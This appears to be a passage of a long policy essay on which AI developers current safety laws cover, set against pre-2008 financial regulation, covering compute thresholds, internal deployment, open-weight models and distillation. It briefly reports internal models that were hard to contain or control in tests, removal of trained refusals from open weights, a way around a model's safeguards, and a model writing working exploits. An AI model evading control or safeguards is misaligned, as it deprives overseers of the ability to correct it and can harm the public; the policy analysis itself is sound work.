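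Critics worry more about the links to other institutions. The Center for American Progress' *Private Credit Poses Risks to Americans’ Savings and the Financial System* points to private credit funds' ties to pension funds, insurers and banks, which could spread losses even without a run on the private credit funds themselves. On present evidence, these ties resemble 2007 more than the funds' own debts do. The defaults of 2025 and the withdrawals of 2026 caused losses and delays but did not stop the flow of credit, though neither came during a deep recession.

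On October 1, 2026, Cook similarly said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system for the time being, but that officials needed more information about it (Volkova (2026), in *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). In her March speech, she said that Federal Reserve staff test how a shock might spread among banks, funds and insurers, but often lack detailed data on who is exposed to whom and have to make "informed guesses." The official stress tests do not fill this gap, because they measure the first losses at each bank and leave out what happens when other firms respond by selling assets.

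Stanley Fischer, the committee's first chair, had warned about the same lack of data in a 2015 speech called "What We Don't Know Could Hurt Us." Vigna (2026) pointed out in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box* that in June 2026 the Federal Reserve still had a limited view of these markets, while banks were lending more to them.

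## Whom do AI safety laws cover today, and whom do they leave out?

A bank needs a charter, but a company in the United States or the European Union can train an AI model without permission. AI safety laws mostly impose duties on a developer once its model or its revenue passes a numerical threshold. The usual one is a training-compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

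### Counting the operations

A model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them as the model works through a huge amount of text, which the developer has cut into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and four more to correct the parameters. That gives the usual estimate:

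Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, or a 1 followed by 25 zeros. American laws use 10^26, ten times as many. The table applies the formula to three models from 2024 whose developers published the necessary figures.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU threshold | Share of American threshold |
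|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 | 78% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 379% | 38% |

Alibaba's model would have crossed the EU threshold if it had been trained on about 5 trillion more tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than Meta's model, but it uses only a small fraction of them for each token, so training it took far less computation. The companies behind the strongest American models do not publish these figures, so outsiders have to guess.

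### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines began a year later. Developers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, but it did not propose changing the dates above.

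The threshold only creates a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is less dangerous than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model below it because of the model's abilities or number of users. The Commission's power resembles the American council's power to designate nonbank financial firms, and it also depends on officials choosing to act.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. The Act exempts developers of free, open-weight models from some documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is large. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original, which is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations for Llama 3.1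 405B. Training that model on another billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^21 operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the threshold, so almost nobody who adapts an open-weight model will take on these duties.

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer generally has to appoint a representative in the EU. That gives the Commission a contact, but fining a company with no European business would still be difficult.

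### California, New York and China

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law's definition, as reproduced by the legal publisher Counsel Stack, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later training as well as the original run. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state government summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

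The definition of a frontier developer is narrower than that of a frontier model. It covers a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. On the natural reading, a company that downloads a frontier model and retrains it with little computing power is not a frontier developer, even though the original training took more than 10^26 operations.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will be overseen by an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the successor to the insurance department that answered the question about credit default swaps in 2000. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and large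 developers must keep ownership details on file with the state, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that adds independent audits.

These laws are narrow partly because broader bills failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison that runs to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while more modest ones that follow industry practice became law. The leading developers were therefore already doing much of what the laws require.

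China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no compute threshold and apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt. A small chatbot company may therefore have to file while a laboratory with a much stronger internal model does not.

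### What a compute threshold misses

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a new model with 30 billion parameters. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter.

| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Writing the tokens: 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
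| Training the new model: 6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Total | 2.0 × 10^24 |

The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate training text as well as the training itself, but the total is still only a fifth of the EU threshold. On the usual reading, this count leaves out the stronger model's own training, which may have taken 10^26 operations or more. A 2025 New York State Senate text of the RAISE bill addressed this gap by also covering any model distilled from a frontier model. The state definitions that the Future of Privacy Forum compared in 2026 are based on the 10^26 figure.

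Later training can make it harder to tell which models and companies the laws cover. Developers now do a great deal of it, often by letting a model attempt problems and rewarding success. Both the EU and California count this computation, so a model like Alibaba's, at 78% of the EU threshold, could cross it months after its release. A regulator would have to follow the model's whole history to know. And if several companies each add some training, perhaps none of them will have done enough to have any obligations.

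Neither law counts the computation used to run a model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, it needs about 2 × 10^18, or 10,000 times as many. It may then solve much harder problems, but its legal status stays the same.

Compute thresholds still have practical advantages. A developer can tell before training starts whether it will cross one, and small companies know they are exempt. The thresholds also cover the companies that spend the most on training. They are a weaker measure of what a model can do, which is one argument for triggers based on the company instead.

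### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a powerful model for months without releasing it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a 2025 federal bill treat this internal deployment, which can carry more risk than public use. Employees sometimes work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

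They identify three gaps:

- **Scope.** It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use.
- **Timing.** Companies assess a model at set points, such as a release, but may alter an internal one continuously.
- **Information.** Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist or what they can do.

The gap in scope is clearest in Europe, where a lawyer could argue either side about whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company that built it. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, but its definition of putting an AI system into service includes the developer's "own use." Under the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the Act, they should assess risks throughout a model's life. But according to Kwon and Casper, the code requires detailed assessments of a model's abilities only on external release.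 The Act's preamble states that the rules for models should not apply to purely internal processes that no customer depends on, then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the rules.

California's and New York's laws expressly cover internal use, but they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The states receive summaries of a company's risk assessments instead of the test results, and no independent body checks the summaries. Under California's law, large developers normally send these summaries every three months, but they may propose another reasonable schedule.

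The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation bill would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and parameters. But its penalties would apply only once a company released a model outside its own custody, and officials would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because oversight depends on information that only oversight could obtain. The Office of Thrift Supervision had a different problem at AIG, because the company's annual reports disclosed the total amount of its swaps. No AI law requires companies to publish a comparable figure for their internal use of AI.

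### Washington's plans

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

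The federal measures that took effect in 2026 were voluntary. A June executive order invited developers to share certain models with the government before release. On September 29, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord said it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. The securities firms' voluntary program of the 1990s had a similar form, and GAO later cited it as a reason pressure for legislation had faded.

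Congress has considered several binding plans, with different ideas of who should be covered.

| Plan | Who would be covered | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of advanced AI, with penalties tied to external release | Introduced September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue, with more duties above $500 million | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
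| FRONTIER Act | Every developer above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Senate draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Still under negotiation in late September 2026 |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led both House efforts. Their June draft would have required large developers to hire licensed outside verifiers. It would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

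Seven weeks later they introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would put a developer in the "large" tier if over the past three years it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The top tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a model. Large developers would also need a public safety plan and yearly audits, and those in the top tier would need a licensed verifier with continuing access to their records.

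The bill places a company above the lowest tier only if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory with nothing to sell could therefore spend billions and stay in the lowest tier, unless interest on its cash counted as revenue. A forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, supported the spending test because it would catch laboratories with modest revenue and enormous budgets, and predicted that it would reach Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company valued at $32 billion.

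The spending test could also miss a developer that spends less. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $140 million. Staff and failed experiments would add to that, but a company could plausibly train a frontier model for well under $1 billion.

The bill deals with internal use better than the one Kwon and Casper criticized. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the commerce secretary could suspend a model's internal use for limited periods if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the public report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, so a model kept inside the company would not need one.

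Under the bill, the official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need 2.5 × 10^25 after two years and would fall outside the law. The official would have to take such efficiency gains into account, but could only raise the threshold, which would exempt more models. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

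The main dispute is whether a federal law should replace the state ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal plan so far but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful on balance. The draft's sponsors wanted one national standard, which state attorneys general would help to enforce. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, including safety transparency, audits and incident reports. Under California's law, a company that has trained a frontier model, earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI in three years must publish a safety plan. The federal bill would not require that company to publish one and would stop California from requiring it.

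The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Senate negotiators discussed requiring companies to design AI products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and letting the government block the release of unsafe models. The proposals concerned models from companies such as Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but negotiators had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*. The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

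### Four groups at the edge

The laws concentrate on a few large companies that release their own models. Four other groups have lighter duties or none.

| Group | Rules that reach it | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller or low-compute developers | EU designation below 10^25 operations; California's basic duties above 10^26, whatever the revenue; China's filing rules for public services | In the United States, any model below 10^26 operations, including strong ones made by distillation |
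| Users and modifiers of open-weight models | EU duties after a very large modification; ordinary criminal and civil law | Nearly all retraining by people other than the original developer, including the removal of safeguards |
| Foreign developers | EU rules for any model on the EU market; American state laws for companies within the states' legal reach | Developers with no local business to fine, whose models people can still download |
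| Internal deployment | Risk summaries in California and, from 2027, New York; parts of the EU code of practice | Independent checks, and models that regulators do not know about |

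## Is AI risk moving outside the law's reach?

The gaps in AI law matter more if activity is moving into them. This could happen in two ways, which would leave different evidence. A rule can push activity out, as higher capital requirements pushed some British lending to foreign branches. An AI ability can also spread to developers the rules don't cover because it is easy to copy, and it would reach them with or without the rules. Loosening a law might bring back activity that left because of it, but it would not stop copying.

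| | A rule pushed the activity out | The ability spread by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The change follows the rule | The change starts earlier, or follows prices and new releases |
| Who moves | Firms or users under the rule | Anyone, including people in places with no such rule |
| Total activity | The covered part shrinks or slows as the rest grows | Both parts can grow together |
| If the rule ends | Some of the activity returns | Little changes |

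### How far behind are open-weight models?

Copying is easiest when a developer publishes a model's weights. Several groups have estimated how far such models trail closed ones, which customers can use only through a service that the developer controls. The general estimates below come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, and from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has also measured hacking ability, as has the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

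| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot | 93 days |
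| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

Raschka measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown by 29 days. An estimate made on the day an open model is released therefore shows the lag at its smallest.

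Epoch AI's October figure comes from its own index of hacking ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind, and its simulated networks had no defenders.

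The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 benchmarks and put open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter lags may understate how far behind open models are. The estimates also rest mainly on closed models that the public can buy, so the true lag is longer if companies had equally good models in private use earlier.

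The spread of advanced abilities to open-weight models is well documented, but it can be explained without safety laws, and no evidence so far shows that those laws caused it. If AI safety laws had slowed the companies they cover, open models should have caught up after the laws took effect. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average general lag was about three months in October 2025 and has been four since January 2026, when California's law began to apply. AISI found a narrower gap in hacking than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but Chinese developers have had many other reasons to improve their models' hacking abilities.

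### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer, or withdraw the model. It loses all three options when it publishes the weights, and people who download them can often remove the model's trained refusal of harmful requests. Some open models refuse few such requests to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it.

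A developer can instead weaken a dangerous ability before release. Moonshot measured how well its model Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced that ability (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The reduction probably lasts longer than a trained refusal, but other people can still retrain the model.

Publishing weights does not exempt the original developer from the law, but Amazon's model, Ergo, may fall below the American threshold of 10^26 training operations anyway. Raschka lists Ergo as using 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters for each token. Pretraining would therefore reach the threshold only with about 300 trillion tokens, some 20 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. Later training also counts, but it would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

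Observers disagree about how much harm has followed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six versions, at roughly $1,000 each. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that GLM-5.3 was as capable as the closed model that alarmed security experts in April, and that little had changed a month after its release. After a wave of serious software flaws emerged in October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted he was nervous about it. He makes a good point that an attack needs several steps besides finding a flaw. But a month or two is too short a time to judge, because copies of the model will remain available for years.

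### The dispute over distillation

A developer can also partly copy a closed model by training on its answers (distillation). On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale." Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that Anthropic had already written to senators in June about what it called "the largest known distillation attack" against it, which it blamed on Alibaba.

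Reuters reported in November that distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build a competitor in their terms of service. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

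Moonshot credits its own designs for the jump in performance of Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro. The Chinese commentator She Zongming, in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), points to new methods for training and for handling long texts, which Moonshot could not have copied from a competitor's answers. But a company can invent a better design and still train its model on someone else's output, so the new methods do not rule out distillation.

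She also argues that K3.1 Pro improved after American companies had strengthened their defenses against distillation. That fits Raschka's figures, in which Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on release and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. If copied answers were the main source of Moonshot's progress, the lag should have grown once those answers became harder to get. But this evidence covers only two releases from one company, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected earlier. The companies on each side hold the records that would settle how much copying took place.

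Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, helps abilities spread to developers outside American law, but nobody has shown that it is the main cause of that spread. American safety laws do not explain why developers use it, and a shortage of computing power is a more likely motive. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Distillation lets developers do more with limited computing power, and American limits on chip exports have made that more attractive.

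The Chinese government already regulates public AI services, and it could stop Chinese companies from publishing their strongest models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) suggests it might do so if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure would then lose access to new versions, though they could keep the ones they had downloaded.

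### Two weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026 a government ordered a leading model off the market and then let it return, which allows a rough test of whether users move when a rule tightens. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12 it received an export control directive to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The directive covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more powerful model that Anthropic had given to only a few customers. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

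The government did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed the concern was a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had turned up only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a process set out in law. The only standing federal process at the time was the voluntary review in Trump's ten-day-old executive order, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* said the government had never before used export controls to block access to a running model, as opposed to chip shipments or weight transfers. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic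 restored access worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported.

Most of the evidence on what users did comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between hundreds of models. Nikkei Asia found that Chinese models processed 25 trillion tokens there in the last week of June, more than twice as many as at the end of May. It linked the jump partly to the directive, which had made companies fear that an American model could suddenly become unavailable.

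The weekly figures in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the episode, point to a smaller effect. The post's table groups five Chinese companies together.

| Share of tokens on OpenRouter | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
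| All five Chinese companies | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points after the directive, but the Chinese companies' combined share did not rise. Z.ai gained mostly at the expense of other Chinese companies. It had also published GLM-5.2 only days after the directive, so part of its growth would have happened anyway. The zeros for Z.ai are slightly wrong, because the post's daily figures show that an older GLM model had between 1% and 2% of the traffic in early June. Correcting them would turn the group's flat share into a small decline. Chinese models processed many more tokens in June, but so did the service as a whole.

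The shift toward Chinese models had also begun months earlier. Park, writing for Forkast, cites CNBC's finding that Chinese models accounted for 4.5% of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025 and at least 30% in every week after February 8, 2026. Price explains much of the shift. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, against $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Lindy, a startup with 25 employees, had been spending more on AI than on its whole staff. It cut the cost of running its models by about 95% when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek in June.

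If the directive had been the main cause, some users should have returned in July, when Fable 5 was available again. But a later Fortune article (2026) put Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens at a record 58% in the middle of that month. This doesn't rule out the directive, since people who switched may not bother to switch back, but the record share fits better with a steady move toward cheaper models.

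The move also looks smaller when measured in money instead of tokens. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that open-weight models received only about 15% of customer spending on OpenRouter up to April 2026, about a third of their share of tokens. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 people in charge of AI at American companies and found that open models received only 4% of spending on all models, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix in *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). Chinese companies received 89% of the spending on open models, so their share of all spending was under 4%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and has an interest in that result, but spending data from the payments company Ramp also show American closed models far ahead.

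The directive plausibly pushed some users to Chinese models, but the figures do not support a large shift. The directive was also an export control aimed at two products. An ordinary safety law, which requires plans and reports from developers, gives users much less reason to leave.

The directive could not keep Fable 5's general level of ability out of foreign hands for long. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index when its weights came out on November 4, less than five months after Fable 5's release. But open models were further behind in hacking ability, which a general score does not measure, and AISI points out that defenders can use the months before open models catch up to find and fix weaknesses. Uren (2026) therefore went a little too far in arguing in June that progress in open models made the debate over access to closed ones moot.

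### Products held back and training moved abroad

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe because of its rules. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next models for images and text in the European Union, and Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there until the spring of 2025. These cases show that rules can change where a company sells, but Meta objected mainly to privacy law and Apple to competition law. The companies' decisions left Europeans without products that people elsewhere could use, but did not move the risk anywhere.

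Some training has moved abroad too, again because of rules other than AI safety laws. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers, where they could use American chips that export controls kept out of China. There is no well-documented case of a developer moving its training to escape an AI safety law. A developer would gain little from such a move, because neither the EU's rules nor California's depend on where the data center is.

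Most large developers have chosen to comply with EU rules because Europe is too large a market to give up. By August 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

That incentive is weaker for a company that earns little there. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Such an order can restrict an app or a website, but Italians could still download DeepSeek's published model weights.

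### The strongest models and who can use them

The most capable models that the public can use still come from a few American companies that the new laws were written to cover. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index Raschka used, 31 points above the best open model. In hacking, two closed models tied for the lead in October with 171, while GLM-5.3 scored 160. CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, had judged in the summer that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models.

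This is good evidence that frontier models are still within the law's reach, but it is less reassuring about any particular danger. If a model needs a certain level of skill to help with a serious attack, the first models to reach that level will probably belong to covered companies. An open model may reach it several months later, and from then on a rule for the leading companies controls only some of the models that can help with such an attack.

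The covered companies may also keep their best models to themselves. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

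OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

Companies have reportedly held these models back because they fear what the models might do, not because they want to avoid the law. The effect on oversight could still be similar, since many legal duties begin only when a company releases a model. A company that withholds a dangerous model may be acting responsibly, but regulators know least about models that haven't been released.

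If Axios's sources are right, powerful internal models exist, but no public evidence shows that regulation has made companies keep them inside for longer. It plausibly will, because a government that can switch off a released model within hours, as the June directive showed, gives a company one more reason to use its best model only for its own work. To test this, researchers would need to know when each company finished training a model, when its employees began to use it and when customers got access. Companies do not routinely publish the first two dates.

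## How far does the comparison with 2008 hold for AI, and which financial remedies carry over?

Bank capital rules once pushed risk into places the rules didn't cover, but nobody has shown that AI safety laws do the same. Even so, the comparison with 2008 influences policy. In 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, the Treasury secretary and several researchers backed plans for AI borrowed from finance. Those plans will work only if AI resembles finance in the ways the plans depend on.

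### Where the cases match

| | Finance before 2008 | AI in 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive to escape a cost | A conduit cut the capital needed for $100 of loans from $8 to 80 cents or nothing | Safety laws mostly require plans and reports | Weak |
| Dependence on covered firms | Banks guaranteed the conduits' debt | Some developers train on leading models' answers | Partial |
| Poor visibility | Regulators had no central record of what dealers owed each other | Regulators do not know which internal models exist | Close |
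| Shared weaknesses | Most large firms had bet on housing | Developers use similar methods, data and suppliers | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Coverage in form only | The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) at AIG; the SEC's voluntary program | Risk summaries that nobody checks; a voluntary accord | Close |

Conduits would have lost money under a full capital requirement, so the capital rules explain why they existed. AI developers have reasons other than regulation to publish a model or keep it private. Distillation saves money, but mostly on computing rather than compliance.

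A conduit also needed its bank's guarantee for as long as it operated, because it had to keep selling new short-term debt. Regulators could have restrained it at any time by raising the capital requirement on that guarantee. A developer that distills a stronger model needs that model only while collecting its answers, so limits on the leading companies' customers can slow copying but have no effect on a finished copy. The leading company also does not have to pay for harm done with the copy, whereas the banks paid for their conduits' losses.

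In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech (2026), a professor of financial law, argues first that governments have to set up reporting duties before a crisis, because "you cannot act on a risk you cannot see." He is right, but reporting was not enough at AIG, whose examiners missed the danger even though its annual reports gave the total of its swaps.

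The evidence on shared weaknesses is thinner. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, suggests how problems could spread between AI companies. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on a competitor's, and several companies may rely on the same cloud provider or the same safety tests. Mehta concedes that nobody yet measures these links, and that supervisors needed decades of reporting before they could measure the links between banks.

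### Where the comparison breaks down

AIG collapsed because its contracts required cash when prices fell. A dangerous AI model can do harm without any creditor panicking, so there is no equivalent of a run to stop. But there is also less warning, because no market continually prices the chance that a laboratory's model will cause a disaster. Mortgage securities lost value for more than a year before AIG's rescue, and collateral calls from its customers showed how bad things were getting.

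AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort either. The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG, and Maiden Lane III could later cancel AIG's swaps. A government can have a closed model switched off within hours, as the June 2026 directive showed, but it cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) defends open models but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control."

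The same letter explains that a ban would do harm because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses before attackers do. Companies and researchers also use open models for work that has nothing to do with avoiding rules. It is hard to make a similar case for conduits that were profitable only because of a capital rule.

The last difference is that AI has no supervisor comparable to the one banks had in 2008. When Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies that year, they came under an agency that had examiners, capital rules and money to lend. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models only since August 2026. In the United States, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Extending regulation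 to more companies would achieve little until someone can supervise the companies it already covers.

### Rules triggered by a company's size

Entity-based regulation has a mixed record in finance. Thousands of fully supervised banks survived 2008, but supervision did not keep Washington Mutual from failing or Citigroup from needing a bailout. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating AI developers this way because they think training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

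Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It worked through a problem before answering and did better on many tasks when it had more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, but its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed that month. More thinking time can make up for less training, and a threshold based on training doesn't count the computation used while answering.

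The count is also hard to define. Lawmakers have to decide whether it includes failed training runs and what a model learns after its release. If a covered model invents a better design and the company uses it to train a small model, lawmakers would also have to decide whether the small model is covered, and each state might decide differently. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would not require a count, but it would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities.

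Some risks do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a research secret, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might do what none could do alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore suggest that regulation cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The table applies their spending threshold and the American compute threshold to five invented developers.

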